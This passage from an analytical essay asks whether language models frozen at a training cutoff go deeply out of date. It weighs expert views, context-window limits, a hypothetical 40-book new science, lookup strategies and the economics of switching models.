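Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram agrees about the bottleneck. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin says that models are now limited more by a poor understanding of new and changing contexts than by a lack of intelligence, and that this understanding should go into the weights. Engram works on this problem, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

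The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying in a comment under Patel's essay, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from a few examples, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree. A little fine-tuning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problem.

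That reply supports the case for AI in general more than the case for frozen models, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Greenblatt's more relevant point is that on most tasks, problems other than a lack of on-the-job learning hold models back, such as getting confused during long pieces of work. Newer models have improved on such problems without learning anything after release. The claim that notes carry over little has also weakened since 2025, because the best models now improve at a board game from their own notes almost as much as people do.

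Patel's argument supports a limit that applies from the day a model is released, because even a new model can't build up context the way an employee does. Age would make this limit worse only if newer jobs depended more on unwritten skill, and there's no obvious reason to expect that.

### What Amodei said about context

Patel put the same objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, which Fortune (2026) dates to February 13. Amodei compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought learning in context, together with the broad knowledge that models gain in training, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he didn't know for sure and said there might be gaps.

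Patel suggested that programming may be a special case, because the code is a written record of nearly everything a new programmer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. He added that context windows had hardly grown for about two years, and that people reported models getting worse as the windows filled up. Amodei answered that nothing fundamental prevents longer contexts. He said performance may drop because developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones, and that the remaining problem is storing a great deal of data on the chips.

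Later results give each of them some support. In the LEAPS tests, commercial models recalled stated facts from long prompts, which fits Amodei's account, but they did much worse at inferring patterns, which is closer to what a video editor does over six months. A written record of that work would also be too long for the leading context windows, which still hold one million tokens. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, six months of working days come to about 13 million.

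Amodei's position is more moderate than "context is enough". Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and Amodei gave it a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. The claim was about how much models could do with today's methods, at a company that releases new models every few months. Amodei didn't suggest that a model frozen in 2026 could handle documents from 2036.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a wider split among specialists. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that models stuck at roughly current levels would still transform the economy.

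### Chains of prerequisites

The strongest argument for deep obsolescence concerns new fields of knowledge, and it has supporters among AI safety researchers. Linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, is their usual example:

1. A field like linear algebra is a web of concepts that depend on one another. An eigenvector makes no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices.
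2. A person learns such a field over weeks or months, and the learning physically changes the brain. Sentences that were gibberish in the first week become easy to read.
3. A frozen model's weights don't change, so it meets the last page of the textbook with the same weights as the first.
4. Past a certain length of chain, therefore, no textbook in the prompt would let a model work in a field that was missing from its training.

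The architecture makes this more than an analogy. Within a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. If the model works out what a matrix is in layer 40, only the layers above 40 can use that result to make sense of matrix multiplication. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each new concept takes ten. It could then build a chain of at most ten new concepts before it has to produce a token. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many layers a concept takes.)

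Models that reason in writing can at least partly get around that limit. The model can write down a conclusion it reaches in its top layer, and those words enter the bottom layer at the next step. For example, a model might write "a matrix is a rule that turns one arrow into another" and then reason about eigenvectors from that sentence. It can also use the internal records it made while reading earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to rebuild everything from raw text.

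Supporters of the argument answer that the model's own notes are no different from more pages of a textbook. If a mathematician could send her notes back to herself before she had studied the subject, she would still need weeks to understand them. This is true of notes in the new vocabulary, but less clearly true of a sentence about arrows, whose words the model already understands.

The decisive experiment would be to train a large model on data with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and give it difficult problems. Nobody seems to have done this. Talkie's attempts at Python come closest, but talkie was small and had neither a manual nor an interpreter.

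Claude Opus 4.8 is much better than GPT-4o-mini at combining unfamiliar grammar rules, which suggests that models can now handle longer chains of new rules. But those chains had only a handful of steps, whereas learning the material in a university degree takes hundreds.

### A course of 40 books

Suppose a science begins after a model's cutoff, and by the time anyone asks the model about it, a student needs to read 40 books of about 150,000 tokens each to reach the research frontier. The books total about 6 million tokens, so a model could read them once for about $48 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens.

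Reading it with understanding is harder. A million-token window holds six of the books, but seven come to 1,050,000 tokens, so a model reading book seven can't keep all six earlier ones in view. It could condense each book to 15,000 tokens, which would fit the entire course into 600,000 and leave room to work. But that would remove nine-tenths of every book, probably starting with the worked examples and exercises.

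The alternative is to leave the books on disk and look things up. Say each book introduces 100 new terms, so the course has 4,000, with a 200-token definition for each. A question mentions five of them, and each definition uses two other new terms, which need defining in turn. If familiar words take over after three further rounds, the model needs at most

5 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 75 definitions

or 15,000 tokens, which is almost nothing. If the chains run ten rounds deep, the same sum gives 10,235, more than the number of terms in the course. The model would then need the entire glossary, or 800,000 tokens. Even that fits in the window, though only just.

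Using the definitions is the difficult part. If every definition matters and the model applies each one correctly 99% of the time, it has a 47% chance of getting through 75 of them without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 93%, but for all 4,000 definitions it is still less than 2%. Experts don't work through every underlying definition. Most engineers think of an eigenvector as a direction that a transformation stretches without turning, and they seldom need the definitions beneath it. A model can take the same shortcut if somebody has written that description for it.

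Lookup can probably replace learning when the question names the thing to look up, the entry leads back to familiar words within a few steps, and the model can check its result. Filling in a new tax form meets these conditions, and so does converting a dose into a unit introduced last year.

Looking things up works badly when the hard part is noticing which idea applies. An engineer who hears that a footbridge sways when crowds walk across it may think of eigenvectors, because each natural pattern of swaying corresponds to one. But the question contains no word that would lead a search engine to a linear algebra textbook. With 40 books of 20 chapters each, the model could send a sub-agent to check every chapter for relevance. That would take 800 sub-agents reading 7,500 tokens each, and add $48 per question. Even then, the sub-agent reading chapter 19 would need to have read the previous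 18 chapters to recognise the connection.

So a frozen model could probably answer an exam question about the new science but would struggle to do research in it. This is a guess from combining separate pieces of evidence, as no experiment has tested a course of this size.

### Writing for an old reader

A document's distance from the training data depends on its wording as well as its subject. An author who knows what a model lacks can make the chain it has to follow much shorter by explaining everything in older terms. The experiments with word grids and Kalamang showed that the form of an explanation matters.

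Few people will want to write for a twenty-year-old model, but a newer model could do it. A model trained in 2046 would have learned from both the new science and plenty of text from the 2020s. It could rewrite a 2046 report for a model frozen in 2026, one task at a time. It could translate the newest terms directly into the old ones, so errors wouldn't accumulate over twenty yearly translations. A person who knows the field could do the same job more slowly.

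The closest thing to a test is the Brainfuck experiment, in which ready-made helper code greatly improved the results of two of the weaker models but barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5. The benefit of outside help evidently depends on the ability of the model using it.

Translation is also better at conveying results than expertise. One page could tell a reader from 1850 what a smartphone does, but explaining how to repair one would take something like the 40-book course. Anyone with access to the 2046 model would also need a reason to use the old one. It might be much cheaper to run, or the only one a regulator had approved.

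An old model could also call a program built on science outside its training data, much as a shopkeeper can take card payments without knowing any cryptography. The program's inputs and outputs would have to be in terms the model knows. The model can pass on a safe dose in milligrams, for example, but if the program returns a warning that uses new vocabulary, the model again needs a definition. The model is also poorly placed to notice when the program has gone wrong.

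### Does reasoning age?

The rules of arithmetic don't go out of date as facts do, and neither does the ability to compare two reports of the same event. If much of a model's usefulness comes from such abilities, its usefulness should decline much more slowly than its knowledge. The company earnings test supports this, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of its recall after its cutoff but not its ability to forecast from supplied accounts. Talkie also did about as well as its modern twin at arithmetic and basic language understanding.

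The main contrary evidence is Daily Oracle, in which most models read later news articles less accurately, although some of that drop may come from models remembering the older events. Apart from talkie, none of the models in these tests was more than a few years past its cutoff. The tests show that reasoning declines little over a short period, but they provide little evidence about what happens over twenty years.

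### New mathematics from old weights

Frozen models can produce knowledge that wasn't in their training data. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on long-open problems in areas such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the results before the model's release. It also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs line by line. The tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the price of OpenAI's Sol model.

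Language models had already begun to produce research-level proofs in February. OpenAI (2026) reported that at least five of its model's attempts at the First Proof problems, which leading specialists contributed, were probably correct. At least two of those problems had been open for years before the specialists solved them.

This shows that a frozen model can do more than repeat what it has read, but not that it can absorb a completely unfamiliar body of knowledge. The problems come from established fields, whose concepts appear in decades of papers and textbooks that the training data must have included. The model combined those concepts in a new way, whereas in the 40-book course the concepts themselves are new.

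Mathematics is also unusually well suited to trial and error, because a proof checker can reject bad attempts without risk. A better test would give a model textbooks from a field that began after its cutoff and ask it to prove something new in that field. Developers can run this test once such a field exists, if they keep the old weights.

### Gwern on pretraining and context

The essayist Gwern thinks context and weights add to each other and may even reinforce each other, whereas many of these arguments treat them as alternatives. Gwern was commenting on *When Memories Get Good*, a post suggesting that notes passed from one model to the next could replace weight updates for most purposes. Gwern recommends that people publish their notes and documentation where web crawlers will find them, so that the next model will have that material in its weights and its context window will be free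 for newer information.

Gwern used his own website as the example. In early 2026, he expected Claude Opus 4.6, which had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, to know some of the site's essays and newer features, but not its latest documentation or style manual. The manual would still have to go into the prompt. A later model might know both the documentation and the manual.

On this view, a line of models can keep learning although each one is frozen. That seems right for public material that people discuss a lot, but it works less well for the shopkeeper. A private note about lorries on Mill Street won't reach the training data, and a single obscure web page may leave little trace in a model's weights. The old model also gets no benefit from what its successors learn, so the view, if anything, strengthens the case for replacing it.

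### Dropped before it fails

A model can lose all its users while it is still usable. An organisation deciding whether to switch compares the yearly saving with the one-off cost of testing the new model and rewriting its instructions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a help desk spends $40,000 a year on an old model and could get the same quality from a new one for $10,000. If switching costs $20,000, the help desk recovers that in eight months. A hospital with the same bills but a $2 million approval process for new models would need 67 years. Old models are likely to stay in use longest in organisations like the hospital, where switching is expensive.

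When a developer retires a closed model, customers can no longer use it, even if it is still useful. A model with published weights stays usable as long as someone has a computer that can run it, so any evidence of deep obsolescence will probably come from these models.

In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the computer scientist Colin Raffel asks whether the race to replace models will continue, and compares it to the history of airliners. Before the Boeing 747, airliners had been getting faster for years, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic one. About sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost. Language models might level off in the same way.

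Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that training costs rise about fivefold each year, and leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. Three more years of that growth would bring its spending to $1.25 trillion. Small open models with good surrounding software are reportedly approaching the usefulness of the best closed models of late 2025. Raffel describes a case in which Claude Fable built an entire system for taking screenshots to make a two-line change to a web page, and thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done that job better.

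If Raffel is right, deep obsolescence matters more, because people would keep using the same models for decades, as airlines did with the 747. But developers might refresh those models with much less compute than the originals took. Raffel also cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the compute, on text that is two years more recent. Few people would then have a reason to teach an old model a new science through its prompt. Raffel's question is about capability, though, and many tasks that don't seem to need a better model still need current facts.

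### One year, ten years, a century

How much of this is evidence and how much is conjecture depends on how far ahead one looks.

| Time since cutoff | What the model probably lacks | Basis for the judgement | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Recent facts and some software changes | Direct tests on many models | Out of date, but useful with search and documents |
| Ten years | Much of its factual picture, and perhaps a few whole fields | Extrapolation from shorter gaps | Useful for ordinary work, doubtful in new fields |
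| A century | Most institutions, technology and science | Conjecture, and one family of small models | Perhaps usable only through a translator |

There is strong evidence that over one year, frozen models go out of date but remain usable, a pattern that "shallow obsolescence" describes well. They read news from after their cutoffs about as well as older news, and most of their failures come from not searching or from finding the wrong page.

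Over ten years, the greatest uncertainty may be whether frozen models will face rivals that keep learning. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. One of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, commenting on his essay, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. Oak Lab hopes to build its ever-learning system, with a trillion parameters and a power budget of 20 watts, within five to ten years, according to The Next Web (2026). If any of these forecasts comes true, frozen models will have rivals that can study the 40 books properly. An old model could still summarise contracts or sort correspondence with the help of an up-to-date glossary.

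Nobody knows whether a frozen model would still be usable after a century. If each decade added one 40-book course that other subjects came to rely on, a model frozen in 2026 would be 400 books, or 60 million tokens, behind in 2126. Storage and price would hardly matter by then. The model's usefulness would depend on whether each course built on the one before or could be learned separately, and on whether anybody had kept a translator that could explain the courses in the English of 2026.
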